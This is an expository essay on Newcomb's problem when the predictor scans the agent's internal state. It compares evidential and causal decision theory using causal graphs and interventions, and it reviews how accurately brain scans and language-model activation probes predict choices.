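# Decision theory when a predictor reads the agent's internal states

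## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that scans the agent

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and values. The agent faces two boxes and may take either one particular box or both. A highly reliable predictor has already put money in that box or left it empty, depending on what it predicted the agent would do. Two principles of choice that seldom conflict in ordinary life favour opposite acts here, and philosophers have used the problem for more than half a century to distinguish theories of rational choice. In one version, the predictor bases its prediction on an inspection of the agent's brain, program or dispositions (standing tendencies to choose one way in a given situation) before the agent chooses.

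William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend, David Kruskal of Princeton, at a cocktail party. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick described the party as "the most consequential party I have attended". He wrote about the problem in his dissertation and made it famous with his 1969 article "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

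### From the 1969 problem to the scanner

Nozick's article describes a being whose predictions the agent has every reason to trust. As far as the agent knows, the being has never mispredicted the agent's choices, and it has often been right about other people in this same situation. One box contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. The being also leaves the second box empty if it predicts that the agent will randomise, for example by tossing a coin. It makes its prediction and fills the boxes before the agent chooses. The agent knows all of this. Taking only the second box is called one-boxing, and taking both is called two-boxing. In the original story both boxes were opaque, but later authors usually make the $1,000 visible. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) do this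 in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* and note that the change does not affect the structure of the case.

Nozick found that almost everyone thinks the answer is obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is, with many thinking that "the opposing half is just being silly". In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose two-boxing and 31.2% one-boxing, according to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, which also quotes Nozick's remark. Martin Gardner gave Nozick much of his 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, after Nozick had read the letters responding to an earlier column. Of the first 148 correspondents, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 two-boxing. Most of the rest thought the conditions impossible or contradictory, and five proposed some form of cheating.

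In the same column, Nozick suggests that the being might be a graduate student from another planet, testing a theory of terrestrial psychology, who measures the state of our brains before predicting. Others have since made the scan part of the story from the start. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, Gallow describes an evil genius who scanned your brain years ago and has now handed you a sealed envelope. It contains a cheque for £1,000,000 if she predicted that you would pay her £1,000 today, and one for only £1,000 if she predicted that you would refuse. You keep the cheque whether or not you pay. Paying corresponds to one-boxing. Her predictions are right only about 60% of the time.

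The scan doesn't change the payoffs, but it explains how the prediction comes to match the choice, which the 1969 story leaves open. The condition of the brain before the choice affects the measurement and later affects the choice. The match therefore doesn't require backward causation, in which the choice would alter the earlier prediction, though several of Gardner's correspondents thought the problem might force us to accept it. In this report, the internal state, S, is the agent's condition before the choice, and a scan is any inspection of S, whether the predictor images a brain, reads source code or measures activity inside a neural network.

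In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026), the predictor examines each participant in one room and fills the boxes, and the participant then has ample time to think in a second room. This order also matters, because thinking done before or during the scan could influence what the predictor finds, in which case the two principles need not conflict.

### The running example

Put $1,000 in the visible box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in the opaque one. Suppose that the agent cares only about the money and values each extra dollar as much as the last. Write A for the act and P for the prediction that the predictor draws from the scan. The payoffs are:

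| | P: one-boxing | P: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| A: one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| A: two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the scan accuracy, r, be the probability that the prediction is right given the agent's act, and suppose r = 0.99. The predictor then correctly predicts 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. "Right 99% of the time" could also mean that 99% of the agents whom the predictor expects to one-box go on to do so. Schmidtz and Wright credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with pointing out that neither reading entails the other. For example, if only one agent in a hundred one-boxes, a predictor with r = 0.99 fills the opaque box for as many two-boxers as one-boxers, so half of its one-boxing predictions are wrong.

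### Two rules, two answers

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by their expected value conditional on the act being performed. For each act, EDT weights the possible payoffs by how likely each prediction is, given that act:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin, and would do so even with a far less accurate scanner. If the scanner is right with probability r, one-boxing is worth r × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000,000. One-boxing is worth more whenever r is above 0.5005, a cutoff that many of Gardner's correspondents worked out for themselves. At the 60% accuracy of Gallow's evil genius, one-boxing is worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. The two principles therefore conflict even when the scan is only slightly more accurate than a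 coin toss.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the outcomes they can be expected to cause. Probabilities in CDT may depend on the act, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts it, the theory takes this dependence to be causal "rather than merely evidential". By the time the agent chooses, the million is in the opaque box or it is not, and nothing the agent does can put it there or remove it. Let q be the agent's probability that it is there:

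One-boxing: q × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of q. It is better whether the box is full or empty, so decision theorists say that it dominates one-boxing. The calculation does not use the accuracy r.

Many of the one-boxers who wrote to *Scientific American* took this argument for an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that it is not, because a person who accepts it fully expects to get $1,000 and still thinks two-boxing is the better choice. In the dialogue *Newcomb University*, a character follows this reasoning in a building whose power outlets scan the brains of people who approach. If an outlet predicts that you will stick your finger in, it shocks you when you do and shocks you slightly harder when you don't. If it predicts that you will leave it alone, it gives no shock either way, and it plays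 a pleasant tune if you touch it. Touching is better under either prediction, so the character puts her finger in "to reduce getting shocked", though people who leave the outlets alone seldom get a shock.

Decision theorists generally require that the states in the columns of a payoff table be independent of the acts in the rows before dominance reasoning applies. Whether Newcomb's problem meets this requirement depends on whether the independence must be statistical or causal. In the usual table, the columns are whether the million is in the box. These states depend statistically on the act, since the million is much more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing, but the act does not cause them. The table can also be drawn with the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", in which case neither act dominates. These states have the same probabilities whichever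 act the agent performs, but they depend causally on the act, because the prediction has already been made and the act determines whether it is right.

Nozick had considered the statistical reading in 1969 and rejected it because of cases like this one, which he retold in Gardner's column. A man knows that his father is one of two men, only one of whom carried a dominant gene that kills people in their middle thirties and also gives them a scholarly bent. The son would somewhat rather be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be strong evidence that he has the gene. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to reason that the son should therefore play baseball to avoid the disease, because his choice of career changes what he should believe about his father but not who his father was. He concluded that dominance fails only where the act influences the state.

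Nozick did not regard the parallel as a proof. He wrote that anyone who decides a hard case by pointing to an easy one must also explain why the hard case is harder. When the predictor is a scanner, that explanation may not favour two-boxing. The son's paternity plays no part in his deliberation, but a scanner may be reading the internal states that the agent will use to weigh the arguments about the boxes.

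### Causal graphs

Causal graphs help to show exactly what the scanner reads and what the agent controls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, this kind of modelling goes back to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and modern work owes most to Judea Pearl and to Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines.

A causal graph consists of nodes and arrows. Each node is a variable, something that can take different values, such as whether a student studies or whether she passes the test. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly influences the second. The graph contains no loops, so following the arrows from a node never leads back to it.

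Two variables can move together although neither affects the other. The textbook chapter *Intervention* gives the stock example: ice cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather sends people both to the ice cream stand and into the water. Temperature is a common cause, with one arrow running to sales and another to drownings. Once you know the temperature, sales carry no further news about drownings, and the temperature then screens off the one from the other. The philosopher David Papineau gives an exact condition, which amounts to this: W screens off Y from X when learning Y changes the probability of X, but makes no difference to it once W is known. In symbols:

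Prob(X | Y) ≠ Prob(X), but

Prob(X | Y & W) = Prob(X | W).

Papineau stresses that we can hold W fixed in this sense without an experiment, by looking at the probabilities among cases that share the same value of W.

An intervention sets a variable from outside the graph, so that the variable no longer depends on its usual causes. Pearl's notation for this is do(). Suppose you observe that nobody bought ice cream today. You may infer that the day was cold and that few people drowned. If the town council instead bans ice cream, sales also fall to zero, but you learn nothing about the weather, and swimmers are in as much danger as before. In the graph, the ban deletes the arrow from temperature to sales and leaves everything else in place.

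MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, apply this notation to a Newcomb predictor that has been right 99% of the time. They add the agent's predisposition to one-box or two-box as a common cause, with arrows to both the act and the prediction, because an arrow between the two in either direction would misdescribe the causal facts.

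The causal graph for a predictor that scans the agent is slightly more detailed. Let D be the agent's decision procedure, the rule that turns its beliefs and preferences into an act. D causes S, the agent's internal state at the time of the scan. S causes both the prediction P, through the scan, and the act A. P and A together determine the payoff. Neither P nor A directly causes the other, because the prediction is finished before the act begins and the agent cannot see into the opaque box.

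Suppose, for illustration, that half of all agents are in a one-boxing state and half in a two-boxing state, and that the prediction and the act each match the state 99.5% of the time, with independent errors. Prediction and act then agree about 99% of the time (0.995 × 0.995 + 0.005 × 0.005 ≈ 0.990), so an onlooker who sees an agent one-box should be about 99% confident that the million is in the box. An onlooker who already knows that the agent was in a one-boxing state should be 99.5% confident, whatever the agent then does, because S screens off A from P. If someone physically forces the agent to take only the opaque box, an onlooker who knew nothing about the agent should remain at 50%, because the forced movement is no evidence about S.

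EDT treats the agent's own act as the onlooker treats an observed act. It conditions on A, which is evidence about S and therefore about P. CDT evaluates do(A), which removes the arrow from S to A, so the act provides no evidence about the prediction. For an agent in this population that starts at even odds, CDT calculates an expected payoff of $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, the same $1,000 difference as before. Whether a real choice works like an outside intervention is disputed.

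The graph does not require the agent to treat A as the node it sets. An agent that could set its internal state, S, or its decision procedure, D, would change both the prediction and the act. This raises the question of which node an agent facing the scanner should treat as its choice. *Intervention* calls this the question of the "locus" of choice, and suggests that the answer will largely determine which decision theory a person ends up with.

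Some of Gardner's correspondents planned to decide firmly on one box while the predictor could still take note of the decision, and hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor. A predictor that relied on interviews would give every agent a motive to promise to take one box, including agents who meant to take both. A scanner examines the state behind the promise. If the predictor can read S directly, would it still learn anything from what the agent says about its intentions, and could the agent gain anything by misreporting them or by deceiving itself about what it will do?

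## What a predictor can read and how accurate it can be

Philosophers have imagined predictors that use sources ranging from one interview question to a complete copy of the agent's mind. The source affects how accurate the prediction can be and whether the agent can still change course afterward. What the predictor has already read also affects how much more it can learn from what the agent says.

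### From social category to full program

The crudest source is the agent's social category, such as education, age or nationality. The predictor learns from this how often people in that category one-box. Thinking about the boxes won't change an agent's category, but it can easily lead the agent to choose differently from most people in it.

A predictor can also use correlates, which accompany a choice without producing it. For example, if the agent's eyes keep returning to the visible $1,000, the agent may be leaning towards taking it. Neal gives a more remote correlate: being under 180 cm tall probably has little effect on how anyone chooses, but it could help a predictor because it makes the participant more likely to be a woman, and women and men might choose differently. The agent can change its mind after any such measurement. It can also control its eye movements without changing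 which way it leans.

A brain scan might instead detect a present intention. This is better evidence of what the agent will do, because the intention will help cause the act if the agent keeps it. But agents can drop an intention when they reconsider. Some of Gardner's correspondents planned to decide firmly on one box and then switch, which could have beaten a predictor that read only their intention at the time.

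They would have had more trouble with a predictor that read their dispositions. A disposition concerns what the agent will do when it faces the boxes, so it includes any tendency to abandon an earlier intention. Someone may sincerely intend to one-box and still be disposed to give in to the dominance argument at the last moment. A disposition normally takes effect through later deliberation, but that deliberation can still produce a surprise if the agent thinks of an argument new to it or an accident interrupts its reasoning.

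A predictor that has the agent's full program and all the input it will receive can in principle work out what the agent will do. If the program is deterministic, later deliberation cannot make the prediction wrong, because that deliberation is part of running the program and the predictor has already taken it into account.

For any predictor that reads an internal state, accuracy depends on how well the scan identifies the state and on how reliably the state leads to the act. Call the first probability s and the second t. In the half-and-half population of the running example, with independent errors,

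r = s × t + (1 − s) × (1 − t).

The second term covers cases where the two errors cancel out. If intentions survive deliberation 80% of the time, a scan that identifies them correctly 90% of the time predicts the agent's choice with 74% accuracy. Even a flawless scan reaches only 80%, because the agent may still change its mind after the scan.

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, argues that this gap between state and act undermines the idea of a common cause. If the predictor reads a state that precedes the decision, the agent might depart from it, so he holds that the predictor has read the wrong state. If the relevant state is the decision itself, it comes too late to cause the prediction, unless causes can work backwards. He concludes that no ordinary causal account fits the problem. But an earlier state only has to be a good indicator of the later decision, and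 t measures how good. EDT and CDT disagree as soon as r exceeds 0.5005, so t can be well below 1.

### Joyce's and Neal's conditions

In a 2018 essay in the collection that Gallow reviews, the philosopher James Joyce set out five conditions for a Newcomb problem. Two of them describe a brain scan. The first is that each possible act has its own type of brain state, and the agent is certain it will perform the act if and only if it was in the matching state earlier. The second is that the agent takes the prediction to be correlated with that earlier state. Neal matches the other three to conditions on his own list that concern the timing of the prediction, its accuracy, and the agent's freedom to reconsider. Joyce allows the accuracy to differ between one-boxers and two-boxers.

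Joyce's first condition requires the agent to estimate t as 1. In the running example, every error would then come from the scan. However much the agent reconsiders, it is certain that its earlier brain state was of the type that matches its final choice. Gallow describes a contribution by Reuben Stern, who suggests instead that an agent who thinks it should two-box should also think that its choice may be unpredictable. By Joyce's definition, such an agent isn't facing Newcomb's problem.

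Neal objects that a predictor need not look at brains, and that looking at a brain state isn't enough for highly reliable prediction. He lists thirteen conditions of his own. The participants are human and must include some one-boxers, some two-boxers and some people inclined to think carefully. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, and the participants know how accurate it is. The participants care only about the money from this one episode.

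The most demanding condition is the one he labels (k): nothing that the agent knows about itself should change the accuracy it expects. Let C mean that the prediction is correct, and let B stand for everything the agent knows, including private memories and how its deliberation is going. Condition (k) then requires

Prob(C | one-boxing & B) = Prob(C | two-boxing & B) = r.

EDT must use the agent's own probabilities, and a predictor's success rate with other people may not apply to the agent. If the agent can already tell from B what the prediction is, the act gives no further evidence about what is in the boxes, and EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does.

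A predictor can have a good record even though condition (k) fails, as happens when participants randomise. Suppose that half of them one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart, but can't foresee how each random choice comes out, is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. An agent who has settled on 0.8 can infer that the predictor expects one-boxing and that the million is in the box. For this agent, the probability that the prediction is correct is 1 given one-boxing and 0 given two-boxing, rather than 0.8 in both cases. Neal therefore considers a weaker condition for such cases, which requires only that the agent's overall probability of a correct prediction equal r.

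### Predicting from categories

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, imagine a game show with an oracle called Cassandra, who interviews the contestants and predicts their choices correctly 99% of the time. A single working parent one-boxes and wins the million. Cassandra asks another contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she two-boxes and finds the opaque box empty.

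Neal thinks the story mocks two-boxers, and replies that the student isn't facing Newcomb's problem. She knows what Cassandra asked and how philosophy students tend to choose, so she can work out before deciding that the box is empty. Two-boxing then gets her $1,000 instead of nothing. Neal tries to repair the story by making her a former military intelligence officer who is new to philosophy and hasn't heard what her fellow students think. She can no longer infer the prediction from the fact that she studies philosophy. But she may now suspect that a predictor with a good record on philosophy students isn't especially good at predicting former intelligence officers, so condition (k) fails again.

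Neal's own predictor divides the population into categories and estimates what proportion of each would one-box. Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% one-box, and 20% to a category in which 55% do. If it always predicts the majority choice in each category, the predictor will be right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. Neal requires these two accuracies to be equal, and the predictor can make them equal by randomising. If it predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one, it will be right about 77% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers. No other choice of probabilities gives a higher equal accuracy with these two categories.

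The predictor has to deceive people to get the estimates. Their answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money in front of them, so it has to stage false Newcomb problems, perhaps with bribed witnesses to testify to its accuracy. If the data don't support the accuracy it claimed, it lowers the claim and tries again with new people until the claimed and real accuracy match. Neal admits that nobody is likely to do this, but it could be done with existing technology.

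Finer categories should give better predictions, but their number grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million categories, and estimating each one by counting would take hundreds of millions of participants. A statistical model that uses the attributes only in pairs needs 231 parameters, but it assumes that larger combinations don't matter.

Condition (k) is harder to guarantee than accuracy. If the agent has no idea which category it is in, the condition holds exactly. Such ignorance is plausible if the categories depend on something like brain volume. The condition can also hold if the agent knows its category but has no reason to think that people in it choose differently from anyone else. In Neal's example, the predictor is right 70% of the time. With two equally common categories, the agent should expect 70% accuracy. If the categories contain 80% and 20% of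 the population, a member of the larger should expect about 72% and a member of the smaller about 63%. Similarly, an agent with a private trait that the predictor ignores and only 20% of people share should expect about 56%.

All these figures exceed 0.5005, so EDT still recommends one-boxing. But they rest on simple assumptions about the agent's prior beliefs, and other assumptions reduce EDT's preference for one-boxing further. In Neal's most lopsided example, a member of the smaller category should expect the predictor to be right with probability 0.769 if it one-boxes, but only 0.287 if it two-boxes. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth $769,000 and two-boxing $714,000, a difference of $55,000, compared with $399,000 at a uniform accuracy of 70%.

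### Why near-perfect accuracy may require simulation

Neal doubts that a predictor could ever reach an accuracy like 0.9999 by sorting participants into categories. The predictor could keep adding attributes, down to the strengths of individual connections between neurons, but each participant would then differ greatly from everyone in its data, so general statistical patterns would help little. To use so much detail, the predictor would need to know how a brain works and simulate the particular participant's brain.

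A participant's choice might depend on whether a certain memory happens to surface, or on whether a pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation. Neal concludes that a predictor could get such cases right only by simulating the participant's thoughts and the room in detail. The participant might then be unable to tell whether they are the original or the simulation, which changes what they should do.

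Some careful thinkers may be almost perfectly predictable without any of this, such as a philosopher who has defended two-boxing in print for thirty years, or a committed one-boxer. A predictor dealing only with such people could look up their publications and might seldom be wrong. But each of them would know that their publications revealed their likely choice. The veteran two-boxer would be confident that the opaque box was empty, and would expect the predictor to be wrong in the unlikely event that she one-boxed. High accuracy is easy to achieve here because the agents know as much as the predictor does, which condition (k) rules out.

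We don't know whether anyone could simulate a person well enough to predict their choices. Under classical physics, the predictor could measure every molecule to any precision. Under quantum mechanics, no one can copy an unknown physical state exactly without disturbing it, so a perfect simulation is impossible. A coarser copy might still be enough if thinking depends only on the larger features of the brain. Neal guesses that a fairly faithful copy is possible in principle, but that for some people it would quite often choose differently from the original.

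None of this applies to an agent that runs on an ordinary digital computer. Computers are designed to make exact copies, so if the agent deliberates in an artificial environment with no outside input, the predictor can run a duplicate on a faster machine and see what the duplicate does before the original chooses. Neal sets this case aside because he takes the standard problem to be about people.

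### Measured accuracy in people and language models

In an experiment by Shafir and Tversky (1992), which Neal describes, 40 people answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player gains by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate. The experimenters then offered them a Newcomb problem for stakes of around a dollar. They said that a program from MIT had analysed the earlier answers, and that 92% of one-boxers had found the larger prize, compared with 17% of two-boxers. No such program existed, and 65% of the participants one-boxed. Shafir and Tversky afterwards found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because they chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people.

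Brain imaging has done no better at predicting comparable choices between two options, though the studies used choices that people make for no particular reason. Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, asked people in a scanner to press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. The participants watched a stream of letters and reported which one was on the screen when they decided. A classifier predicted the correct button around 60% of the time from brain activity up to about seven seconds before that moment. Soon, He and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting free choices for abstract intentions*, found a similar accuracy about four seconds ahead when people chose whether to add or subtract numbers.

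Electrodes inside the skull allow more accurate predictions, but closer to the act. In *Predicting action content on-line and in real time before action onset*, Maoz, Ye and colleagues (2012) studied epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for clinical reasons. Each patient played against an opponent, raising one hand at a signal and winning money if the opponent raised the other. Half a second before the signal, a system using the electrode recordings predicted in real time which hand the patient would raise, with 68% accuracy in two patients. A later version averaged 83% on stored recordings from seven patients.

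An accuracy of 60% would be enough to make EDT and CDT disagree, but these experiments don't show that a scan could predict a choice between the boxes that accurately. The people in the scanner had no arguments to weigh, and the patients had no reason to raise one hand rather than the other, except to be unpredictable. Slezak proposes building a Newcomb predictor that uses the readiness potential, electrical activity that scalp electrodes detect about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding. A computer would fill or empty the opaque box in that interval. Slezak gives no measured accuracy. Neal calls such a short interval "ridiculous" because the participant would have done all the thinking before the prediction.

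Researchers can record a language model's internal activations and train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the model's choice from them. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did this with two small models that write out their reasoning before deciding whether to call an external tool. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen tool call above a randomly chosen case without one. It differs from r, and guessing scores 0.5. Just before the first word of reasoning, the probe scored over 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark. Pushing the activations in the corresponding direction reversed the choice in up to 79% of test cases. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on yes-or-no questions and found scores above 0.9 on most tasks. Scores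 were only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning tended to improve the answers most, so early probes seem to be less accurate when the later reasoning helps determine the answer.

A probe that successfully predicts a model's answer may be detecting the next few words rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, probed a model just before its reasoning first mentioned a wrong candidate answer. A probe for the candidate about to appear was right 96.6% of the time, while one for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, against a chance rate of 18.6%. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to read, and they could not establish why. This concern is weaker for probes applied before any reasoning, when the model is not yet about to name a candidate. Even so, on their main task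 a probe at that early point found no sign of the final answer.

### Predictions that the agent can falsify

So far the prediction has stayed hidden from the agent. *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, a 2019 post by the philosopher Amanda Askell, describes a machine that predicts people's next acts with 99% accuracy, and a subject called Bob. When Bob learns what probability the machine gives an act, he performs the act if the probability is below 50% and doesn't otherwise. The machine predicts Bob as accurately as it predicts other people, but it fails when the researchers ask it what he will do when he sees its prediction, because he does the opposite of whatever it answers.

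Bob's procedure needs no randomness, and the machine may know everything about him. But three assumptions can't all be true: that some process predicts every process correctly, that some process always does the opposite of a prediction it receives, and that the second can take the first as its input. Askell compares this with the halting problem, where the usual conclusion is that no program can predict, for every program and input, whether it will eventually stop. The result doesn't trouble her, because prediction fails here only where the prediction itself affects what happens. The machine could also keep a second, private forecast of how Bob will react to the one he sees, and that forecast could be right every time.

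The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if both boxes are transparent. No predictor can be right about an agent who takes both boxes on seeing the million and only one on seeing that the million is missing. An agent with the reverse policy makes every prediction come true. As Neal notes, the prediction here causally affects the choice, unlike in the standard problem.

Slezak also finds a paradox of this kind in the standard problem. He imagines an agent who always does the opposite of what the predictor predicts, and a predictor who always predicts what the agent chooses. The agent would then choose the opposite of what it chooses, which Slezak compares to the sentence "This sentence is false." But the agent can't follow that policy without knowing the prediction, which the opaque box conceals.

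An agent might try to get around the concealment by working out the prediction itself. In 1965 Michael Scriven argued that a person who wanted to avoid prediction could do this, given the same data and computing power as the predictor, and then act contrary to the result. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the predictor and the agent cannot both have enough time to finish their calculations, as Scriven's argument requires. The predictor must work through everything the agent will do, including the agent's own calculation, and the agent must work through the predictor's calculation before it can act against the result.

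## Causal decision theory and interventions on the act

An agent that can't work out the prediction has to choose without knowing what is in the opaque box. CDT recommends two-boxing because the act can't change what is there. We can derive this recommendation from the causal graph. The graph also shows that, when the predictor is a scanner, the derivation treats the act as if it didn't come from the state the scanner read, an assumption that is easy to miss.

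### Cutting the arrow from S to A

In a causal graph, the probability of each variable depends only on its direct causes. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a complete course of events. For the scanner, that is

Prob(D, S, P, A) = Prob(D) × Prob(S | D) × Prob(P | S) × Prob(A | S).

To evaluate do(A), we change only the last factor, as Gallow explains in *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022). For do(one-boxing), we replace Prob(A | S) with 1 where the agent one-boxes and with 0 where it two-boxes, whatever S may be. The factors for D, S and P stay as they were. Adding up over all the possible values of D and S then gives

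Prob(P | do(A)) = Σ Prob(S) × Prob(P | S) = Prob(P).

So the prediction keeps the probability it had before. EDT conditions on the act instead, which gives

Prob(P | A) = Σ Prob(S | A) × Prob(P | S).

The two sums differ in a single term. EDT uses the act to revise the probability of S, and CDT doesn't.

Suppose nine agents in ten are in a one-boxing state, and the prediction and the act each match the state 99.5% of the time, as before. The predictor predicts one-boxing with probability 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.896. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth $896,000 and two-boxing $897,000, compared with $500,000 and $501,000 in the half-and-half population. The mix of agents and the quality of the scan can both affect how often the box is full. But the box is full equally often under do(one-boxing) and do(two-boxing), so two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more at any scan accuracy.

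### Adding an intervention variable

Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, distinguish conditioning on an event from conditioning on an action that brings the event about. The graph represents such an action with an added variable, I, that has an arrow to A, and all the other arrows stay in place. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, requires I to have a value for each act that guarantees the act, plus a value for "no intervention", under which the act depends on S as usual. Stern also requires that I not vary with the act's other causes, so interventions to one-box can't be more common among agents who were already in a one-boxing state.

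The Causal Markov Condition, the central axiom of this kind of modelling, determines whether I is evidence about the prediction, P. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* (2021), explains in plain terms that two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or they have a common effect whose value we already know. The only route between I and P runs through the act, which is a common effect of I and S. I is therefore independent of both S and P as long as the agent doesn't yet know what it will do.

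In the half-and-half population, however, an onlooker who sees someone one-box can infer with 99.5% probability that the person was in a one-boxing state. If the onlooker then learns that an intervention produced the act, the probability falls back to 50%, because the intervention explains the act, which is then no longer evidence about S.

The agent can now use one rule, maximising conditional expected value, and its expected payoffs will match CDT's with an intervention and EDT's without one. Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, proves more generally that in causal graphs without loops, the probabilities we get by cutting arrows are also conditional probabilities.

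Meek and Glymour concluded that the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory "does not turn on any difference in normative principles" (quoted in Gallow). Both sides could agree to choose the option that is evidence for the best outcome. According to Stern's *Decision and Intervention*, Meek and Glymour think the two sides disagree about whether an intervention occurs when someone decides, with causal decision theorists holding that one does.

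The diagnosis appeals to people who find two-boxing sensible but are uneasy that, as everyone agrees, one-boxers can expect to be better off. It seems a truism that we should choose whatever we expect to leave us better off. Some causal decision theorists accept that Newcomb's problem simply rewards irrationality, but Stern, in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* (2026), is not satisfied with that answer. If Meek and Glymour are right, two-boxers can keep the truism, because they should expect *intervening* to two-box to leave them better off than intervening to one-box.

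Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, defends a similar reading of CDT. The question "What should I do?" is vague, and causal models let us replace it with the precise question "If I were to intervene on my act, which act would have the highest expected payoff?" Hitchcock thinks that CDT answers this question correctly and that making the question clear is itself progress. I think he is right about the second point.

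 But a clear question can still be the wrong one for an agent whose choices a scanner foresees.

### Whether the decision can escape the scan

If the predictor foresees whatever the agent decides, it is hard to find anything that could serve as I. Wolfgang Schwarz argues this in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*. The predictor's errors might come entirely from the scan, in which case the agent's state fully determines the act (t = 1 in the earlier notation). The act then has no independent cause, so an intervention in the technical sense can't occur. But the agent still has a decision to make. Robots also face decisions, and many people study decision theory because they want to program robots. Schwarz thinks that a theory of rational choice shouldn't require the agent's will to be independent of its own causes. Functional decision theorists raise a related complaint,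 that under CDT an agent whose state determines its act has to imagine something impossible.

The errors might instead arise because the state doesn't quite determine the act. Schwarz imagines that random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes cause it to one-box. These fluctuations are independent of S, so they count as interventions. But the agent's beliefs and desires don't influence them, so finding out how well it would do if its muscles twitched doesn't help it decide what to choose.

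These cases pose a dilemma for the interventionist. If the decision comes from the agent's beliefs, desires and reasoning, a good enough scanner can detect them, and if it comes from something else, it hardly seems to be the agent's decision.

Stern replies that agents only have to *represent* their choices as independent of the factors they are considering, even if the choices aren't independent. On his view, a choice is genuine only if those factors don't cause it, and the standards of practical rationality apply only to genuine choices, however rare these may be. He cites a precedent in Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that for us, our present choices are irrelevant to anything in the past, although other people can treat them as signs of it. Joyce and David Velleman similarly hold that if an agent regards herself as free, her beliefs about what she will do need not match the evidence.

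If people make genuine choices, the predictor's accuracy needs explaining. As Gallow understands Stern's answer, few people do, and an agent to whom the norms of rationality apply should regard itself as one of the exceptions. But every other participant could have said the same, and the predictor was right about 99% of them. In the half-and-half population, it would be right about interventions only half the time, so it could reach 99% only if interventions made up at most 2% of the acts. An agent who thinks it is much more likely than that to be intervening needs evidence that it is unusual. It may have to see its choice as free in order to deliberate, but that isn't evidence that it differs from the other participants.

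### How much doubt is enough

Stern (2019) argues in *Decision and Intervention* that an agent may reasonably be unsure whether it is intervening. Even a little doubt matters a great deal for an agent who maximises conditional expected value.

Let q now stand for the agent's probability that its act is an intervention, and suppose that q is the same for both acts. Let m be the probability that the box is full if the agent does intervene. If it doesn't, the prediction is right with probability r. In millions of dollars, the acts are then worth:

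One-boxing: q × m + (1 − q) × r

Two-boxing: q × m + (1 − q) × (1 − r) + 0.001

The term with m is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. One-boxing is worth more whenever

(1 − q)(2r − 1) > 0.001.

At r = 0.99, the agent should one-box if its doubt, 1 − q, exceeds about 0.00102, or roughly 0.1%. Even at 60% accuracy, a doubt of just over 0.5% is enough. If the agent is sure that it isn't intervening, the formula gives the familiar cutoff of r = 0.5005. So an agent who follows Meek and Glymour's shared rule will two-box only if it is almost certain that it is intervening, and the predictor's record suggests that it should be far from certain.

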